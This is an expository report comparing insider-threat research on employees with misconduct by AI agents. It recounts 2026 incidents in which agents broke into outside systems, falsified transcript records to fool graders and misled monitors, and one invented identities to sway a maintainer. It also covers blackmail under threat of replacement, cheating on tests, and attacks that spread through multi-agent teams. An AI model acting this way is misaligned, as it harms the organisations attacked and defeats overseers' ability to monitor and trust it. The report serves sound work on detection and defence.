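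On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the repository. Investigators found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the system. They took the system offline, removed a credential that many agents shared, and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were communicating again by a different method. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Shared passwords and incomplete lockouts had also helped many of the 2005 saboteurs.

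Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to a store of stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the intruders.

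Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. It began searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

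AISI was much faster. Its general network monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that a tool built to watch agents could have caught the behaviour sooner.

| Incident | Agents | What led to discovery | Delay |
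|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude incidents found in July | One in each run | Search of old transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | One | Follow-up search | About 7 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion | About 700 attackers in a team of 1,200 | Internal alert, then matching credentials | 9 days after the break-in |
| AISI tests | Mostly one | Network alert | 3 days |

### Reckless or deceptive

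In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

The new verdict rests partly on experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its actions. Editing the transcript to make the internet look more real led the model to mention more often that it might be real, but the model carried on at much the same rate. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

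Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. The experiments are stronger evidence for this than the models' own explanations, although many reruns started from transcripts that already contained misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, 90% of reruns stopped if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% did if the reminder had come three turns earlier. The research model had originally stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its good behaviour was partly luck.

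An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the chain of thought after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Other safeguards, including monitors that block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

OpenAI's agents were reckless and deceptive, but they were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were only small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors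 see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Investigators should therefore be wary of any record that a suspect agent could have altered.

The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide from people. This finding is uncertain because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

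No agent told a human what was happening. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and one noted that there was "No user" to notify. By comparison, up to 39% of the employees in MITRE's experiment reported a suspicious recruitment message. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A detector that looked for an agent behaving differently from its teammates would have flagged one of the few that did not take part.

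In AISI's main case, an agent invented identities to influence a maintainer and, when someone challenged its code in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had seen no clearer case of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

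### Staged tests with a motive

A year earlier, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether agents would act against their employers when given a reason to. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, with access to email and a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, a single agent learns from the company's email that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, with 100 runs per model. In a different scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

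The researchers varied two triggers: a threat of replacement, and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new direction. Either trigger alone could produce misconduct, and almost all the models behaved properly when neither was present. These triggers resemble the dismissals and disputes in the sabotage cases. Unlike those cases, the experiment had a control condition, so it can show that the triggers caused the misconduct.

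Critics usually object that the scenarios are contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the agents few options between blackmail and failure, and had placed the compromising information conspicuously close to the threat. An agent might treat such a set-up as a puzzle with an intended answer, or it might suspect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

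The 2026 incidents answer part of this objection, because the agents harmed real organisations in situations that nobody had designed to provoke them. However, investigators attributed the behaviour to persistence at a task, with no visible role for replacement or a grievance. The incidents also complicate the idea that agents behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation but still did harm, perhaps because a simulated attack seemed to have no victims. In Anthropic's later re-creation of a misconfigured security test, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate re-creation of the PyPI incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic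 is cautious about what those results imply for real systems.

*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested remedies from insider-risk practice in the blackmail scenario. The study drew on the critical-path model and covered 10 models and 66,600 samples. Without any remedy, the agents blackmailed the executive in 38.73% of samples on average. When they could raise a concern through an external channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%. Adding a bulletin about compliance lowered it to 0.85%.

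This suggests that most of the agents preferred a legitimate way out when they had one that worked. The guaranteed pause also removed the deadline that made blackmail useful, so a mailbox that nobody reads might be much less effective. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used the affair as leverage even with no threat or conflict of goals, so removing those triggers is not always enough. A reporting channel might have helped the OpenAI agent that saw nobody to notify. It would have little effect on the hundreds of agents that never considered reporting anything, or on a compromised agent carrying out an attacker's instructions.

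### How common misconduct is

AISI tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on security tasks. All five tried to cheat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Nobody knows what share of employees attack their employers, and the earlier calculations assumed one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. GPT-5.4's cheating rate is 141 times the higher of those rates. The gap per task is even wider, because each run is one task, while an employee completes many. The table shows how this difference affects a detector that catches 90% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases.

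| What the detector looks for | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders among employees (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs | 10 in 122 | 62% |
| Cheating by GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 75% |
| Break-ins found in Anthropic's first search | 6 in 141,006 | 0.08% |

About three quarters of the detector's alarms about cheating by GPT-5.4 would be right, but nearly all its alarms about break-ins by Claude would be wrong. An operator must therefore decide which kind of misconduct to look for before asking how common it is. Later agents also reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the 10 runs in 122 were not independent, and that figure should be treated with caution. The same problem arises wherever misconduct spreads from agent to agent.

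TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, citing the Guardian, reports that researchers documented nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' orders in ordinary use between October 2025 and March 2026. In one case, an agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails without permission. Reported cases rose fivefold over that period. Without knowing how many tasks agents carried out, nobody can calculate a rate or tell how much of the rise came from wider use.

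Cheating is also different from betrayal. An agent that cheats takes a forbidden shortcut to the result it was asked for, while an agent that betrays its operators uses its access against them. Cheating is more like an employee skipping a required check and signing the form anyway, which is surely far more common than sabotage. Tests of cheating also have to give agents an opportunity to cheat, and everyday work may offer fewer such opportunities.

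Cheating may still be a precursor of worse misconduct. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. But where cheating is as common as it was with GPT-5.4, it does little on its own to predict which run will end in a break-in.

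## Experiments with an insider planted in a human team

The case records of employees have no comparison group, and investigators had to reconstruct each insider's behaviour after the harm. Some researchers have avoided both problems by setting up a team, paying or tempting one member to work against it, and comparing that member with innocent colleagues who do the same work at the same time.

### A leak in a simulated police office

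In *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change*, Taylor, Dando and colleagues (2013) paid 54 psychology students £50 each to act as police investigators for six hours. The students worked in teams of four on fraud, human trafficking and drug cases, and had to decide whom to arrest and where. No student could open every database, so they had to share information, which they did by email because the offices were silent.

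The day had four rounds of about an hour each, the first for practice. At the start of the second round, the researchers took 14 randomly chosen players out of sight of the others and offered each £20 to find a piece of information about a suspect and email it to an outside address. They made similar offers in the third and fourth rounds, with harder targets, the last of which was in another team's database. The insiders knew that teammates could report suspicions to the organisers. Nobody refused an offer, and nearly everyone delivered the information.

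A program then calculated the share of each person's words that fell into certain categories. The researchers expected insiders to write more about themselves, to sound more negative, and to use more words about thinking, such as "should" and "maybe", because they were doing two jobs at once.

| Share of words in emails (%) | Round 1, before recruitment | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
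| Personal pronouns, insiders | 7.88 | 8.67 | 7.61 | 5.33 |
| Personal pronouns, colleagues | 7.15 | 5.72 | 5.45 | 5.83 |
| Thinking words, insiders | 13.45 | 16.38 | 12.17 | 12.52 |
| Thinking words, colleagues | 16.01 | 13.47 | 12.48 | 13.68 |
| Negative emotion, insiders | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Negative emotion, colleagues | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

In the second round, insiders used about 50% more pronouns than their colleagues, a gap of about ten words given that people wrote 325 words a round on average. The gap grew mainly because the colleagues used fewer pronouns, while the insiders used only slightly more. The effect was moderate, with an eta squared of 0.10, so it explained roughly a tenth of the variation. For thinking words, eta squared was 0.07. The evidence on emotion is weaker. The paper's abstract reports greater negative affect among insiders, but the main test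 found no significant effect, and the gap in the second round was less than two words per person.

By the fourth round, the insiders no longer used more pronouns or thinking words than anyone else. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the insiders had learned to cope with their double role. If people can learn this in a few hours, counting such words would probably not have exposed someone like Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow over a period of 22 years.

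A measure of mimicry held up better. People who cooperate well tend to match each other's use of small words such as "the", "with" and "not". For each of nine kinds of small word, the researchers compared its share of one person's words, p, with its share of a colleague's, q:

matching = 1 − |p − q| / (p + q + 0.0001)

The last term only prevents division by zero. If articles make up 6% of one person's words and 4% of the other's, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The overall score is the average of the nine scores. Matching declined for everyone as the tasks became harder, but it declined faster between insiders and their colleagues than among the colleagues. The difference was small (eta squared = 0.05). It is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated each pairing as a separate observation although the same person appeared in several.

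Taylor and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to pick out the insiders using all these measures. It classified 83% of the 54 people correctly using emails from the second round alone, and 93% using emails from all three later rounds. Calling everyone innocent would have been right for 74% of them, so the second-round model classified only five more people correctly. The full model used 15 language measures to separate 14 insiders from 40 colleagues, and the researchers did not test it on anyone new, which they acknowledge may have inflated its accuracy. In the full model, less mimicry predicts guilt in two rounds and innocence in the other, which is typical of a model with too many measures for so few people.

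The paper does not report detection and false alarm rates separately. A quarter of the players were insiders, so any such test would have far lower precision in an ordinary workforce, where insiders are much rarer.

### The leader's dilemma

In *Ethical Dilemma*, Ho, Hancock and Booth (2017) looked for signs of betrayal in the whole team's conversation as well as in the traitor's messages. In their online game, the Leader's Dilemma, small teams solved logic puzzles by text chat for about 40 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The teams competed for play money tied to the value of an Amazon gift card. Each leader submitted the team's answers and reported privately to a game master.

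At the end of the second day, the game master offered some leaders a secret bonus. Leaders who accepted would have to share it with everyone if their team came first but could keep all of it otherwise, which gave them a reason to want their teams to lose.

Ho and colleagues analysed 25 players from a 2008 run and 27 from a 2014 run. Every leader who received the offer accepted it. The 2008 leaders sabotaged their teams, for example by submitting wrong answers after the team had found the right ones, while the 2014 leaders only left their teams' mistakes uncorrected. The researchers think the difference came from how the two game masters applied the rules.

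The betrayed teams' language changed differently in the two runs. In 2008 the share of words such as "no" and "never" rose by 1.1 percentage points after the offer, and emotional language did not change significantly. In 2014 negations stayed level, while emotional words, almost all of them positive, rose by 2.2 points. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teammates may have been vaguely aware that something was going on. A simpler explanation for 2008 is that a team whose leader submits wrong answers has more to argue about. The before-and-after test covered only the betrayed teams, so it can't rule out that any team's chat changes over five days.

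Ho and colleagues conclude that words about thinking were more common in the betrayed teams than in teams whose leaders received no offer. But in their 2008 results, the differences for insight words ("think", "know") and certainty words ("always", "never") have opposite signs, so one of the two types must have been rarer in the betrayed teams.

The leaders themselves were hard to spot. They used more negations than their teammates in both runs, but that could be because they were leading the team. Their messages to the team did not change detectably after they took the bonus. Ho and colleagues interpret this as successful concealment but accept that they had too few leaders to rule out a signal. The statistics on the leaders' private messages come from two bribed leaders and two others in each run, so only a very large change would have been detectable.

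If signs of betrayal do appear in a team's conversation before they appear in what the traitor says, a detector could warn that the team has a problem without identifying the traitor. Even when the alarm was correct, an employer would then have to investigate several innocent people for every guilty one.

### Interviews and larger experiments

After the last round of the police simulation, the organisers told all the players that there had been a security breach. The insiders received an incentive to hide what they had done and time to prepare a story. Experienced police interviewers, who did not know which players were insiders, then questioned everyone about each round. Martlew, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an ‘Insider Language Index’ as a composite measure*, analysed the 54 interviews. They count nine insiders, whereas Taylor and colleagues counted 14.

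The word "I" made up 9.1% of the insiders' words and 5.3% of everyone else's, a large difference (partial eta squared = 0.46). Negative emotion words were also more common among insiders (0.77% against 0.44%). Thinking words did not differ significantly overall, but they made up almost 20% of what insiders said about the rounds in which they had leaked, compared with 14 to 15% for the others. Martlew and colleagues standardised the three measures and combined them into an index, on which insiders averaged 1.82 and the others −0.38.

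The insiders' use of "I" did not closely match when they leaked. They used the word twice as often as the others when describing the first round, before anyone had approached them, but no more often than the others when describing the second round, in which they first leaked. Heavy use of "I" may therefore come from the strain of lying to an interviewer, or from chance in a group of nine.

Martlew and colleagues built and tested the index on the same people, and they give no threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate. They recommend it only as a reason to investigate further, and warn that disgruntled employees who have done nothing wrong may talk the same way as insiders. Shaw and colleagues' results for disgruntled Enron employees support that warning.

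Researchers can recruit far more people online. In *Behavioral Analysis of Insider Threat* (2014), Azaria, Richardson and colleagues collected data from 795 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to learn how people behave when they try to smuggle data out of an organisation. They also developed seven detection algorithms for data in which insiders are rare and most people's intentions are unknown, and called the experiment and algorithms together BAIT. An employer's data are much more like this than like data from a simulation in which a quarter of the staff are malicious insiders. But BAIT covers what individuals do with data and provides little evidence about how teammates react.

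Other experiments have used working adults. In an early one at MITRE, employees used monitored laptops to search the organisation's internal network and the internet, following a scenario that varied their intent. MITRE (2024) more recently compared benign, malicious and "super malicious" participants and reports that anomaly detection did not help to find insiders. Its researchers instead identified clusters of warning signs in how people searched for and collected information.

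Random recruitment is the main strength of the police simulation. The insiders did not differ systematically from their colleagues beforehand, so leaking probably caused at least some of the changes in their emails. But random recruitment also removes the grievances, debts and divided loyalties that lead real people to betray an employer. The organisers had in effect permitted the leak, and insiders lost very little if they were caught. Everyone accepted the offers in both the simulation and the leader's game, which suggests that the players saw betrayal as part of the exercise. Real insiders might show stronger signs because they have more to fear, or weaker ones because they have had years to practise.

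### How trust reduces monitoring

The organisers of these experiments recorded every message regardless of how much they trusted the players, but employers' trust in their staff affects how closely they watch them. Andersen, Cappelli and colleagues (2004), in *Preliminary System Dynamics Maps of the Insider Cyber-threat Problem*, began to map influences like this one as feedback loops, in which an effect eventually acts back on its cause. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, describe the loop that CERT calls the trust trap. The 2005 study covered 49 sabotage cases, and they built their model from the 30 that had enough information.

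The trap depends on the difference between the actual risk of an attack and the risk that managers perceive. Precursors to an attack, such as an insider threatening colleagues or secretly creating an account, are signs of the actual risk. Managers judge the risk only by the precursors they discover, and they discover fewer when they look less hard. Managers who trust their staff may skip checks or let them lapse when other work seems more urgent. They then discover fewer precursors, conclude that the risk is low, and trust their staff even more. As a result they check even less, and the cycle continues until an attack is too large to miss.

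When a company cuts back on checks, its managers may think an insider threat has nearly gone away when they are only noticing less of it. Suppose an insider does ten suspicious things a year and the company has a 50% chance of noticing each one. It can expect to notice five. If it cuts its checks so that the chance falls to 10%, it can expect to notice one, and there is a 35% chance that it will notice none, even though the insider is as dangerous as before. Managers can avoid this mistake by comparing what they find with how much they checked.

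According to *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), Hanssen's case fits the loop well. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and for the places where he left documents, to find out whether anyone suspected him. The system logged every search, but nobody reviewed the logs until he was under suspicion.

Trust could also protect a particular insider. The system administrator described earlier, who destroyed a manufacturer's only copy of its production software, had worked for the company for many years and had a long personal relationship with its owner. His supervisor tried to dismiss him, but the owners overruled the supervisor, and management declined to monitor his network activity. He tested his logic bomb three times on the company's system.

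Band and colleagues found undiscovered technical warning signs in 27 of the 28 sabotage cases with enough information to assess, and blamed inadequate monitoring. They did not compare these cases with employers that suffered no attack. Moore and colleagues state that comparisons of this kind do not generalise confidently to other cases, and that their suggested remedies rest on expert opinion. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive, not predictive. The models describe how trust could erode monitoring, but not how often or how quickly it does.

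Anyone who searches less will find less, so the loop does not depend on human psychology alone. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old test runs. Before that search, the lack of known break-ins was weak evidence that none had happened.

### Why colleagues believe one another

People other than managers also fail to notice. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from a third person. Levine considers this default sensible, even though it leaves people open to the occasional liar, because most people are honest most of the time and constant doubt would make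 cooperation very difficult.

People do not do much better when researchers ask them to look for lies. In a large review of experiments, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo found that people judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised only 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. When the average person calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.2. If one colleague in 1,000 were an insider, a coworker's hunch this accurate would raise the chance that a given person was guilty from 0.1% to 0.12%.

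Most of these experiments asked people to judge strangers from short statements, with no way to check the facts. Colleagues know one another's habits and can compare a story with what happened. Levine emphasises that people outside the laboratory mostly uncover lies later, through evidence, other people or a confession, rather than from the liar's manner. Better instructions may also help a little. Martlew and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of truthful and deceptive messages improved from chance to 68% after learning what kinds of words to look for. Even so, the findings suggest that a team should give its members facts to check, such as a log or a second copy of an instruction, rather than expect them to sense dishonesty.

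### Why colleagues don't report

Coworkers who do notice something may still keep it to themselves. PERSEREC, the US defence centre that keeps the espionage database, studied this problem among people with access to classified information. In *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Wood and Marshall-Mies found that people were willing to report conduct clearly connected to security, such as passing secret documents to someone without clearance. They were reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or other personal problems because they saw little connection to security.

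Colleagues tend not to report early, vague signs such as heavy drinking or money troubles. Their reluctance is understandable, since most people with these problems never betray anyone.

Fear can also keep people quiet. The colleagues whom the network manager watched through a web camera worried that they would lose their jobs if they complained. Taylor and colleagues note that reporting depends on employees' motivation and vigilance, and on their belief that coworkers and supervisors will react well. They base this on research into trust and workers' willingness to raise safety concerns. An employer that wants more reports may therefore need to change how managers respond to them, as well as tell staff what to look for.

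Even when coworkers overcome their reluctance to report a colleague, their reports are of little use if nobody connects them or acts on them. Colleagues and superiors of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, raised concerns about him more than once before he began spying. A supervisor in Mexico City recommended counselling for his drinking. Ames attended one session, and the agency did not tell his next supervisors about the recommendation. In 1984 an officer in New York complained that Ames had endangered other officers' cover by bringing his fiancée to agency housing. Senior managers heard of it, but Band and colleagues found no record of disciplinary action.

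### When trust helps detection

Trust can therefore help an employer as well as expose it to risk. Employees who expect fair treatment have more reason to report what they know, and in many of the cases described earlier somebody knew something before the attack. Moore and colleagues accept that trust also improves morale and productivity, and they warn that punishing an unhappy employee can deepen the grievance and that surveillance can itself cause resentment.

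*Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives* extends this argument with a simulation showing how an employer that makes its staff feel supported could have fewer incidents and spend less on investigations. The supporting evidence is thin, consisting of earlier research, three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. The paper calls the model's assumptions "simple (but arguable)".

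The trust trap is better documented, but the evidence is one-sided because it comes from employers that trusted the wrong person. The evidence that trust encourages reporting comes largely from workplace safety, where a worker who speaks up is usually reporting a hazard rather than a friend. A convincing test would change how randomly chosen departments handle reports, keep their monitoring the same, and count the useful reports each department receives.

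The two arguments also concern different kinds of trust. In the trust trap, managers trust an employee so much that they stop checking, whereas reporting depends on employees trusting managers to treat a report fairly. An employer can encourage employees' trust and still avoid the trap by checking everyone's access under the same routine, including that of its most trusted staff. A routine review of searches in the FBI's case system could have found Hanssen's searches for his own name even if no one suspected him.

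## Experiments with a malicious agent planted in an AI team

Researchers can write a malicious AI agent's instructions themselves and repeat a task hundreds of times, with and without that agent, to measure how much harm it does and how the harm spreads. With a human team, they have to recruit someone to act as the insider, and they can run the exercise only once.

### From a message to an action

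A false message does little damage until other agents rely on it. Suppose the software team described earlier grows to include three analysts that vote on which outside packages to use and a separate deployment agent that can change the live system. One analyst is malicious and reports that it has checked a package and found it safe.

The other agents accept the report because it comes from a colleague and looks like every other report, much as people do in Levine's truth-default theory. An agent that keeps the project's notes writes in the shared memory that the package is safe, but leaves out who checked it. The other two analysts read the note and vote for the package, so the vote is unanimous although only one analyst claims to have checked anything. The deployment agent then installs the package because the team has approved it, though it might well have refused the same request from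 a single analyst.

In their survey of research on agent teams, Yang and colleagues assembled a similar chain from separate papers, and they do not claim that any one study shows all of it. In one documented part of the chain, trusted agents relay outside content to an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it. The violation becomes clear only to someone who traces the request through the whole run to see where it came from and on whose authority it was made. Removing the malicious analyst afterwards would not undo the note, the vote or the installation. Researchers have evaluated recovery from such effects less directly than prevention.

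*HARP* (2026), a benchmark by Rahman, Haider and colleagues, measures how much a small deviation by one specialist in a financial team grows by the time the team decides. Defences that only changed the agents' prompts left most of this amplification in place. Checking the integrity of the full log afterwards made attacks much less successful but caused false alarms. Paul and Nandy changed the architecture of their six-agent team in four ways, which cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%.

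### How the team's structure changes the damage

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one bad member in each of six agent systems, using two methods. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but slipped in errors that its teammates were unlikely to notice. They call such an agent faulty, but it is malicious, because its instructions tell it to do harm. In the second, a program altered the agent's messages, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts.

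| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others, who also talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The team structures ranked in the same order for both language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the performance drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues think hierarchy helped because the agent at the top could choose between several versions of the same work. If so, the benefit comes from having more than one version rather than from having an agent in charge. Each structure was represented by only two systems, which differed in their prompts and number of agents.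 In both linear systems, the researchers corrupted the agent that wrote the code, and all later work depended on that code.

Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. In two of the systems, the team's programming score was four to five points lower when the corrupted agent was one that handed out tasks than when it was the one that carried them out, a difference of seven or eight of the 164 problems.

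Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. Teammates usually caught broken syntax but missed code that ran and did the wrong thing, and a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could persuade them to accept code that still contained it. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because they prompted another agent to ask for a correction that also removed earlier mistakes. A malicious agent therefore has good reason to make its errors subtle, and a test that uses crude sabotage will make a team look safer than it is.

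Huang and colleagues found two defenses that worked well. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one linear team, a malicious coder had lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both defenses, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The inspector was always honest in these experiments, but it could rewrite any message, so an attacker who took it over would have more power than the malicious coder had.

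Newer work suggests that the damage also depends on how the researchers make an agent malicious. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a pool of five honest ones, all small models with about seven billion parameters. They prompted some of the malicious models to misbehave, trained others to give wrong or harmful answers, and altered the internal activations of the rest. In pools where a router sends each question to one model, prompted models lowered performance by 3.2% on average, and models trained by reinforcement learning lowered it by 12.3%. Experimenters who only prompt an agent to be malicious may therefore underestimate what a trained one can do.

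Routers were also the most fragile arrangement, with a worst-case average drop of 35%. When a router picks the malicious model, no other model corrects its answer. Where models debated or gave one another feedback, which is closer to an agent team, the worst drops were 4.8% and 7.1%. Some scores rose. In debates, adding a model trained to be wrong increased the share of school maths problems solved from 65% to 73%. The clean pools had five members and the infiltrated ones had six, so some of the change may come from having an extra member, whether or not it is malicious.

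Yang, Ding and colleagues also tried an outside supervisor that scored each model's first answer and excluded the lowest scorers. Supervisors restored nearly 97% of the original performance on average, but only about 89% on a test of whether models decline requests they should not fulfil. These averages are hard to interpret as a measure of detection. On that same test, the debating models scored 0.298 before any malicious model joined and 0.365 with one malicious member and a supervisor. Excluding only the malicious model would have returned the score to about 0.298, so the supervisor had probably also excluded honest but weak models.

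### Trust between agents

An agent can cause harm without sabotaging any work, by telling a teammate too much. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how trust affects this risk. One agent held sensitive data, such as salaries or an access code, and another asked for help with a task. Someone planning a budget, for example, needs the team's total pay but not each person's salary. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded how often it disclosed more than the task required, across 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios.

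| Model holding the data | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

To summarise how strongly each model reacted to trust, Xu and colleagues calculated the variance of its three rates. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates and m is their mean, then

drift = [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + (r₃ − m)²] / 3

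The drift was 0.024 for GPT and 0.078 for Llama-3-8B. A system with low drift can still be unsafe. With the AutoGen orchestration framework, DeepSeek's drift was only 0.007, but DeepSeek disclosed too much in 38% of conversations even at the lowest trust level.

The experiment's design weakens its evidence about trust. The trust setting directly controlled how strictly the agent filtered its answers and how much detail it added, so more disclosure at higher trust was partly built in. The paper also reports that trust improved the agents' task performance, but the success rates it gives for Llama-3-8B are identical to the model's disclosure rates, so they cannot show a separate benefit.

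Its comparison of scenarios is more relevant to insiders. Agents disclosed too much in 41% of cases when a request was urgent or outside the usual scope, and in 20% when someone was openly impersonating a colleague. Most of the conversations had no attacker. A compromised agent could therefore obtain a lot of information by making requests that sound like ordinary work, particularly urgent ones.

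Two defences reduced disclosure by Llama-3-8B at the highest trust level from 71% to below 40%. One split the sensitive data among several agents, so no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that checked answers before they went out. Splitting the data raised disclosure at the lowest trust level from 5% to 15%, which the researchers attribute to the extra messages the agents had to exchange.

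### True statements that add up to a false belief

An agent can also mislead its team without writing anything false. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes colluding agents that choose true fragments of evidence and arrange them so that the reader infers something untrue. Honest agents read the fragments, reach the false conclusion, and report it in good faith. Another agent, acting as judge, then sees that several honest agents agree and treats their conclusion as fact.

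Checking each statement would not stop this attack, because every statement passes. The judge wrongly treats the reports as independent. Suppose an analyst's report is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so a judge who started at even odds should be 98% sure. If the analysts all read the same fragments and reason alike, the second and third reports add almost nothing, so the odds rise by a factor of about four and the judge should be at most 80% sure. The judge should be even less sure if an attacker chose the fragments.

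Yang and colleagues point out that agents can lose their independence without any attacker, since many teams use the same language model or search the same documents. A unanimous vote of three such agents may provide little more evidence than one vote. A team could reduce the problem by giving its members different sources and recording the source behind each vote.

### Instructions and habits that spread

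Early research on attacks that spread between agents modeled them on computer viruses. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote malicious instructions that led each agent to pass them on to the next. Teams were highly susceptible even when their members did not share all their messages. The paper also tested LLM tagging, which marks messages that came from other agents. Combined with existing safeguards, it limited the spread considerably.

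In the later paper *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent an idea or goal through its instructions and let it persuade the others openly, rather than through hidden instructions. Infected agents also wrote the idea into files, where it survived after the system cleared an agent's working context. The idea did not spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

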